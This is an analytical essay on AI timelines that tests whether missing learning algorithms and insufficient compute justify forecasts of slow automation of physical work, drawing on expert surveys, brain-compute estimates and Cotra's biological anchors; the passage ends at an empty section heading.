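# Algorithm and compute bottlenecks as arguments for long timelines to the automation of physical and engineering work

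## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Forecasts of when machines will be able to do the work people now do range from a few years to more than a century. Much of the disagreement concerns physical and engineering work, such as laying bricks, rewiring a house, turning a patient in bed, or designing a pump and finding out why it leaks. Some researchers expect general automation of such work to take decades, usually for two reasons. They argue that nobody has learning algorithms (procedures by which a machine improves from experience) that would let a machine adapt by itself to situations nobody prepared it for. They also argue that such a machine would need far more "computational bandwidth" (a loose term for both the speed of arithmetic and the speed at which data move in and out of memory) than today's hardware offers.

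Each half of the claim is a bottleneck argument, an argument that a goal is far off because one necessary input is missing or grows slowly. Proponents of the claim use it to support a long timeline. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or automation.

The algorithm and compute arguments have different advocates. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, uses history to argue that algorithms are a bottleneck. In an essay of about 2018, he lists problems that resisted strong incentives. People had been predicting for more than sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemists spent millennia failing to turn lead into gold. The P=NP question (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check) had been open for 47 years, although answering it requires no engineering.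 Brooks concludes that some goals need "lots of new technology, lots of time for ideas to ferment", and he suspects that human-level AI is one of them. The list is a good reason not to assume that effort brings quick results. But Brooks picked these problems because they took a long time, so the list can't be used to estimate how often hard problems do.

The classic statement of the compute bottleneck is an older essay in Scientific American. It argues that industrial robots already have articulated arms good enough for manual work, but that the computer that would serve as a robot's brain falls short. The essay still predicts with confidence that a useful general-purpose robot will come, which is consistent because a shortage of computing power shrinks as computers improve.

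A missing idea also doesn't imply a long timeline. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of those polled, 52.4% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person) requires a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Those three shares total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away. The sample is small and some of the overlap may come from careless answers, but anyone who infers a timeline of decades from a missing idea still needs a separate argument for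 the delay.

### Models, training and compute

A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into an output, such as the next word or a motor command. The adjustable numbers inside it are its parameters, and training sets them. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or an action. In most current systems the parameters stay fixed during inference, which is the basis for the complaint that machines don't adapt. A machine capable of continual learning would learn new things during use without losing what it had learned before.

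Engineers count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training a model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, meaning that it achieves 40% of its peak speed in practice, would finish in 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days.

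Inference takes much less compute per token, about two FLOP per parameter, or two billion FLOP for each token this model produces. But to produce a token, the chip must also fetch the parameters from memory, and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can move per second, may limit its speed long before its arithmetic capacity does. More compute and more bandwidth are therefore different requirements, even though the phrase "computational bandwidth" covers both.

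A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's error and the parameters, data or compute used to build it. It usually takes the form of a power law, with error proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is training compute and a is a small constant. If a is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%. This progress is expensive, but developers can plan for it. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), developers have seen six years of predictable gains from adding computation and data, and newer models often turn out to have abilities their predecessors lacked. Researchers still dispute whether these abilities arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them.

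The same work describes progress as uneven, in that a model can exceed experts on one task and fail at a closely related one. This makes it harder to forecast progress in physical work. A scaling law predicts average error on data resembling the training data, and nobody can use it to work out the year in which a robot will be able to repair a pump.

### Three targets that people confuse

"Automation" can refer to AI that does cognitive work, meaning work a person could do entirely through a screen. It can also refer to AI that does engineering work, some of which happens on a screen (drawings, simulations, code) and some in a workshop, troubleshooting a prototype. Or it can refer to machines that do nearly all physical work at no more than the cost of human labour, which requires capable robots that are cheap to buy and run.

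Most recent claims of imminent automation concern cognitive work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, describes AI systems as already writing most of the code at the companies that build them and as on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. That work is mainly digital. An AI system can write a program, run it and see the result within minutes, whereas people have to cast, machine and assemble a pump before they learn whether it leaks. Someone can therefore accept the whole forecast about AI research and still expect physical automation to take decades, unless the automated researchers then speed up robotics, which is a further claim.

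*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic of its own staff and US adults, gives some idea of how much the type of work matters. Asked whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 91% of staff and 39% of adults said yes, a ratio of just over two to one. Asked about their own jobs, over half of staff but only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, a ratio of more than ten to one. Staff are more optimistic in general and report larger time savings from AI on tasks that suit it, which probably explains part of the wider gap on the second question. But their jobs are also unusually digital, and a programmer and a roofer who agreed about AI progress should still give different answers about their own jobs.

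### What the expert surveys ask

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition does not cover physical work such as bricklaying.

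The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Newspapers tend to omit the condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance only around 2057. The 2057 figure is rough because it combines medians of separate answers.

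AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asks broader questions. One is when AI will reach "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is when every occupation will be fully automatable. Both questions include physical work, and both concern what machines could do, whether or not employers adopt them. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of every occupation being automatable by 2116.

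AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The task date was 2061 in the first round, in 2016. The new figures come from 1,580 respondents, a response rate of about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

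The 56-year gap between the two answers is very hard to defend. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents to the 2023 round really expected the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations. The surveyors can't fully explain the gap, though they think differences in definition and wording contribute. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* favours combining the two sets of answers into one forecast, with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement.

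The 2098 date may reflect a belief about robots, but it may just as well reflect the question's wording, since "occupation" brings to mind a whole person with responsibilities and "task" doesn't. This weakens the date as expert support for slow automation of physical work. AI Impacts' respondents also gave an earlier date for a harder target: they put every task, including physical ones, at 2042, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put non-physical work alone at 2050. Who answers and how the question is worded evidently affect the date more than whether physical work is included.

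The track record of expert forecasts is another reason not to rely on surveys alone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of the software tasks, measured in the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation organisation METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. Surveys can show that long timelines are a respectable opinion, but finding out whether they are right requires examining the reasons for them.

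### The form of a bottleneck argument

A complete bottleneck argument has three premises: the goal requires some input, the amount available today falls short of the amount required, and the available amount grows at a certain rate. If R is the amount required, A the amount available and g the factor by which A grows each year, the waiting time in years is

t = log(R/A) / log(g).

Suppose the shortfall is a factor of 1,000. If the available amount doubles every year, the wait is about ten years. If it quadruples every year, the wait is about five years, and if it grows by 20% a year, about 38. For the wait to be forty years with yearly doubling, the shortfall would have to be a factor of about a trillion, or twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A proponent of long timelines who relies on compute therefore has to show either that the shortfall is enormous or that there is reason to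 expect slow growth.

The same form of argument can also produce fairly early dates. The research organisation Epoch AI built a model, the Direct Approach, that estimates the required training compute from scaling laws. *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs give a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Those inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the considered view of Epoch's staff. The date is reliable only if all three premises are true, and any of them could be false.

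An input that seems necessary may have a substitute. People adapt on the spot, for example, but a company that can retrain its model overnight and send the update to every robot it has sold may not need robots that do the same. Whether that substitute is good enough is an empirical question. The answer matters especially for forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several supposedly necessary steps, such as a well-known forecast of less than 1%, because removing an unnecessary step raises the result.

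The shortfall may be smaller than the argument assumes. For compute, R usually comes from an estimate of the brain's computing power. If compute doubles each year, an error of a factor of a thousand in that estimate shifts the predicted wait by about ten years in either direction. R also depends on the method of learning, because better algorithms need less compute for the same performance. The two halves of the claim are therefore not independent, since the discovery that supplies the missing algorithm could also reduce the compute shortfall.

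The input may also grow faster than the argument allows. Training compute depends on chip quality and spending on chips, while better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP, and the three factors multiply. If, hypothetically, chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and spending and algorithms each contribute a factor of 2, a thousandfold gain takes about four years. A forecaster who counts only the chips would expect it to take about twenty. Forecasters can also overestimate growth, since spending can't double forever.

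The formula doesn't help with the algorithm half, because nobody knows how to measure how far away an undiscovered idea is. That is presumably why Brooks argues from fusion and chemistry. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* tries to bound at least the time after the discovery. It assumes that the brain's learning method contains a "secret sauce" that AI researchers don't yet understand, and argues that once they do, industrial-scale systems for training transformative AI could plausibly follow in under ten years. On that view, a forty-year forecast is mostly a forecast of how long the discovery will take, and it has to rest on evidence about what current methods can't learn.

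## Estimates of the brain's computing power

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is the usual yardstick for R, the required compute, because it is the only known system that can do all the relevant physical and engineering work. If a computer could match everything the brain does with a certain number of FLOP/s, that number would be enough for this work.

Matching the brain's abilities may also take far less computing power than the brain uses. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by studying one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. A low estimate of the brain's computing power therefore supports short timelines more than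 a high estimate supports long ones, because an argument for long timelines also has to show that no design could use less computing power than the brain.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Engineers understand the retina's job well enough to program a rough equivalent. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Moravec, a roboticist, treats each one as signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so the retina's work takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the estimate for the whole brain to 10¹⁴ instructions per second.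 An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

Both steps are uncertain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report, notes that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different light. Neural networks trained to predict the output of real retinal cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The scaling factor ranges from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec once scaled by neuron count and got 10¹³ for the brain, according to his retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Combining these ranges, Carlsmith gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain from Moravec's retina figure,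 and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the neural networks.

Moravec also drew on chess to support his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the near-even match consistent with the estimate. But he doesn't measure that share. If it were 1/3,000, the result would be equally consistent with a brain estimate a hundred times larger.

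Carlsmith applies the same approach to the visual cortex, the region of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. He supposes that fully human-level classification would take 100 times as much compute and that the brain uses 1% of the visual cortex for it, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up", and the others he tries give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

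### Counting synapses and spikes

A more common method counts events in the brain. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Each arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate the push with one addition, so the simplest version charges one FLOP for it:

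FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. Assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second at each synapse, and one FLOP per spike, the estimate is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Each row below changes only one of these assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁵ |
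| 0.1 spikes per second | 10¹³ |
| 200 spikes per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹⁶ |
| An update of every synapse each millisecond, spike or no spike | 10¹⁷ |

The estimate depends most on how often the computer has to do something at each synapse, since the rows for 0.1 spikes per second and for an update every millisecond are four orders of magnitude apart. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each of 10¹⁴ connections. The brain's energy use is good evidence that neurons fire much less often than that. Carlsmith cites Lennie (2003), who used the energy each spike takes to estimate that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, and calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to show higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells.

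It is less clear whether a program can ignore a synapse between spikes. If the synapse's strength isn't changing, there is nothing to compute, so Carlsmith counts only the spikes. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed intervals, which is simpler to program but, he argues, unnecessary. He assigns 1 to 100 FLOP to each spike. The top figure allows for processes such as the gradual opening and closing of ion channels (pores that let charged particles into the cell). At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the range for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

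A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. A simple model of this needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs about 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary. He thinks other signals add little to the total. Chemical messengers that drift between cells are slow and poorly targeted. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would roughly double the total if each needed as much computation as a neuron.

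Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. The more than 30 experts he consulted disagreed with one another, and he warns that the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

### Computation inside the neuron

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers thinks that counts of this kind miss most of the computation. In a blog post on why the singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) is "nowhere near", Dettmers (2015) starts from dendrites, the branching extensions through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and by 2013 experimenters had shown that these matter for processing information. Dettmers infers that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a kind of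 neural network that slides filters over its input, and he calculates its cost accordingly:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 × 50 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

He presents this as a lower bound, because it leaves out gene regulation, protein signalling, glia and learning itself.

In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, Steven Byrnes (2021) objects that the formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch, although most synapses aren't on the same dendrite as a given branch. A program could add up the inputs to each branch and then combine the branches. The number of operations would then grow with 10,000 + 250 instead of 10,000 × 250, a reduction of about 240 times. Byrnes would also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which removes most of the 5 × 5 for past time steps, and skip silent synapses,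 which removes another factor of ten or so. Together, these reductions multiply to about 60,000, close to the 50,000 he gives. He asks readers not to divide 10²¹ by 50,000 and call the result his estimate, since he is only arguing that Dettmers's figure has no good support. In a December 2025 note, he said he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

Dettmers's estimate depends heavily on multiplying synapses by branches, as his figures for Purkinje cells show. These very large neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, number only about 100 million, or roughly one neuron in 860. He gives each one 100,000 synapses and 10,000 branches, and his formula, which multiplies the two, yields 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for these cells, almost half his total for the whole brain. Adding synapses and branches instead would cut the Purkinje figure by a factor of about 9,000.

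The best technical support for Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), because their result doesn't depend on his formula. In this work, which Carlsmith discusses, they trained a seven-layer artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond and very accurately, how a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. Networks like this can require about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, so 10¹¹ cells would need 10²¹. However, the result shows only that seven layers are enough. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018), working with a different type of cortical cell, reached over 90% accuracy by summing the inputs and applying a single nonlinear step. Both groups were predicting simulated neurons, since nobody can yet record all the inputs to a living one.

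### Simulating the brain or doing its job

Byrnes argues more broadly that simulating the brain's biology is a different task from reproducing what it computes. An engineer who simulated every electron in a pocket calculator would need a vast computer to add two numbers. Moravec made the same distinction in 1998. His estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

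For example, Dettmers says that a numerical method requiring little computation can model the spread of charged particles through a neuron accurately enough to reproduce real neural activity. He counts convolution instead, which requires more computation, because researchers know how to make a network learn with it. Part of his 10²¹ estimate therefore comes from his choice of learning method, and a method requiring less computation would lower it. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the analysis much more reasonable for whole brain emulation, the faithful simulation of a particular brain, than for AGI.

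Dettmers answers that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and that evolution optimises most strongly whatever uses the most. If much of the machinery inside neurons did nothing useful, selection should have removed it. Since nobody knows how the brain learns, he finds it arrogant to assume that programmers can do the same job with much less computing power. He also warns against judging by tasks that computers happen to find easy. A program may name more of the objects in a photograph than he can, but he can look at an unfamiliar plant and judge how it would feel and how much water it needs. This is a good point about physical work, because a robot rewiring a house needs to judge the properties of objects much more than it needs to name them.

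Dettmers's evolutionary argument shows at most that the brain is close to the best design for living cells running on 20 watts. It doesn't establish how many operations a chip would need for the same job, because chips have different strengths and a far larger energy supply. The premise is also hard to reconcile with 200 cycles per second, since energy limits the average neuron to about one spike per second or fewer. Dettmers could reply that dendrites keep computing between spikes, but he would then have to show that this activity affects what the brain can do and that no calculation with fewer operations has the same effect.

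Physics is another reason to doubt the words "at least". Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. A computer operating at this limit on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, according to Carlsmith. Dettmers's lower bound is about equal to that maximum, but Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. This makes a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s hard to believe, though it doesn't refute Dettmers, because the brain doesn't have to erase bits the way a chip does.

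Current AI systems are also evidence against the bound, at least for cognitive work. One of Carlsmith's example tasks for the brain was reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. AI systems now do much of this kind of work. A model with 10¹² parameters that produces 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, assuming two FLOP per parameter per token. This is about five million times less than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

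Dettmers could say that this isn't what he means by AGI. In comments written about five years after the post, he stood by his view and called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". But by AGI he means a system that avoids "silly" mistakes the way a competent person does. He accepts much earlier forecasts for a system that only has to solve problems better than people on average. Employers would buy this weaker kind of system if its mistakes were cheap to fix, which is more likely for code than for the wiring in someone's house.

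### The estimates compared with current hardware

A current data-centre chip for AI peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the newest are somewhat faster. A cluster of 100,000 such chips peaks at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The table compares the estimates with both figures. It also includes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a brain at three levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces these estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom's dates are the earliest years in which a million dollars would buy the necessary machine, first as a supercomputer and then as commodity hardware. Kurzweil's dates are as Dettmers reports them.

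| Estimate | Basis | FLOP/s | Chips needed at peak speed | Date the author drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ (instructions) | 0.1 | Cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods compared | 10¹⁵ probably enough | 1 | None |
| *One current chip* | | *10¹⁵* | *1* | |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses × 200 per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 | Hardware about 2020, human-level AI 2030 |
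| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| *One cluster of 100,000 chips* | | *10²⁰* | *100,000* | |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Dendritic computation | At least 10²¹ | 1 million | 2037, 2053 or 2078, perhaps after 2100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 10 million | 2033 or 2068 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Chemistry within neurons | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 2044 or 2087 |

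Most of the spread in the estimates comes from how much of the brain's biology each author wants to copy. By the estimates that aim only to match the brain's abilities, one chip or a few dozen can do enough arithmetic. Even Dettmers's figure equals the peak speed of only about ten clusters. He would object to using peak speed, because slow memory and networks leave much of it unused in practice. He returned to the physical limits of hardware in a 2025 essay.

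A computer also needs memory, which FLOP/s doesn't measure. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stores about one byte, as Moravec assumed, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. A current chip has at most a few hundred gigabytes of fast memory. A program that needed all 100 terabytes would fill the memory of several hundred chips, even if one chip could do its arithmetic.

### Hardware without the algorithm

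Developments since 1998 are a fair test of how much these estimates can predict. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the required hardware in the 2020s. By his own measure he was right, or even a little early, because a chip costing about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Machines that can do people's physical work in general did not appear at the same time. His estimate may have been too low, but a thousand times more computing power is now available to anyone who can pay for a hundred chips. No one has used it to build a robot with a plumber's range of skills, so something besides the speed of arithmetic must be missing.

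The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet according to Carlsmith, researchers still had no simulation in 2020 that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, which the most demanding models require, 302 neurons need only 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of what one current chip provides. The obstacle is that nobody knows well enough what the neurons do. More data may not be enough to find out. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything, and the methods still failed to reveal how it processes information.

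Neither failure proves that AI needs a full understanding of the brain, because training can produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. But training also takes computing power, which an estimate of the compute needed to run a brain-like program leaves out. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, to do the learning, and each robot to get a copy of the result. A forecast based on the brain therefore also needs an estimate of training compute, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to make one.

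## Turning a compute shortfall into a date

The wait for enough compute is easiest to work out in orders of magnitude:

years to wait = orders of magnitude missing / orders of magnitude gained per year.

Suppose the goal takes a million times as much compute as developers have, a shortfall of six orders of magnitude. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and nothing else changes, developers gain 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and close the gap in about 50 years. If training compute instead grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, they gain a factor of 15 a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and close it in about five years. Chips can improve at the same rate in both cases, because higher spending and better algorithms account for the difference.

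### The biological anchors

The most influential calculation of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. For most of her estimates she uses a formula that comes to this:

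training FLOP = F × H × D.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. D is the number of such stretches that training requires, and it rises with the number of parameters.

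Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and expects such a model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Suppose training takes one stretch of experience per parameter, with the horizon as the length of each stretch. If the horizon is 30 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 10³² FLOP. An eight-hour horizon raises the total to about 10³⁵ FLOP, and a one-year horizon raises it to about 10³⁸. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and finds anything from one second to several years plausible.

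The horizon matters a great deal for physical and engineering work. Cotra suggests that short-horizon training could probably automate repetitive but dexterous factory jobs, such as tying knots, gluing and folding. A robot can detect within seconds whether it has folded a shirt properly, but an engineer may not learn for years whether a pump's seal was a good choice. This gives a proponent of long timelines some reason to put engineering at the high end of the compute range. But developers may be able to shorten the horizon. Cotra mentions breaking a long task into parts, rewarding early signs of success, and hoping that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

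She considers six hypotheses about how much compute is required and calls them anchors because each starts from a biological quantity. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
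| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
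| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor needed the most adjustment. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because companies could already afford 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 and had no transformative AI to show for it. Developers have since trained models on more than a hundred times that amount. None of these models can do everything an adult can, which is good evidence that current training gets much less out of each FLOP than a child's brain does. (A child also starts with whatever evolution built in.)

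The evolution anchor treats our average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time. By this count, evolution performed more computation in one second than DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft. Cotra points out that if training had to be as wasteful as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

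Cotra says her weights are judgements. She gives an 80% chance that the compute of the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but can see how someone might say a third. That person's median would be at or above the evolution anchor, which is probably the best case for long timelines that her framework can produce. They would also have to explain why training has done so well on vision and motor control with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. Cotra anticipates the objection that models in 2020 couldn't learn new skills quickly. She thinks they may have been too small to learn how to learn, in which case training larger models would also produce the missing algorithm.

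### From required compute to a year

Cotra's forecast of supply starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025. At her price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, she expects that from then on the price of compute will halve about every 2.5 years, spending on the largest run will double every two years, and better algorithms will halve the compute required every two to three years. She caps spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

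A rough version of Cotra's calculation starts from her median requirement, which Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gives as 10³⁵ FLOP, 8.4 orders of magnitude above the 2025 run. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the three trends together add 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 2.5. At that rate, closing the gap would take 21 years, until 2046. But spending would hit the ceiling in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion, and could then grow only as fast as the economy, which pushes the date to about 2049. Cotra's full model, which uses probability distributions instead of a single requirement, gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

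Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces some of Cotra's inputs with forecasts that superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament, which moves the model's median much later, to about 2090. The superforecasters' answers implied that the price of compute would take 4.1 years to halve and that spending on the largest training run would take 8.4 years to double. The median moves later even though they forecast faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Spending made the largest difference. Many of the superforecasters had multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor, which gave $35 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2024. By 2023, estimates of actual costs had already passed that figure.

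They themselves put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs. But they counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, and they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. Most of their scepticism evidently had nothing to do with the supply of compute.

### What happened to training compute

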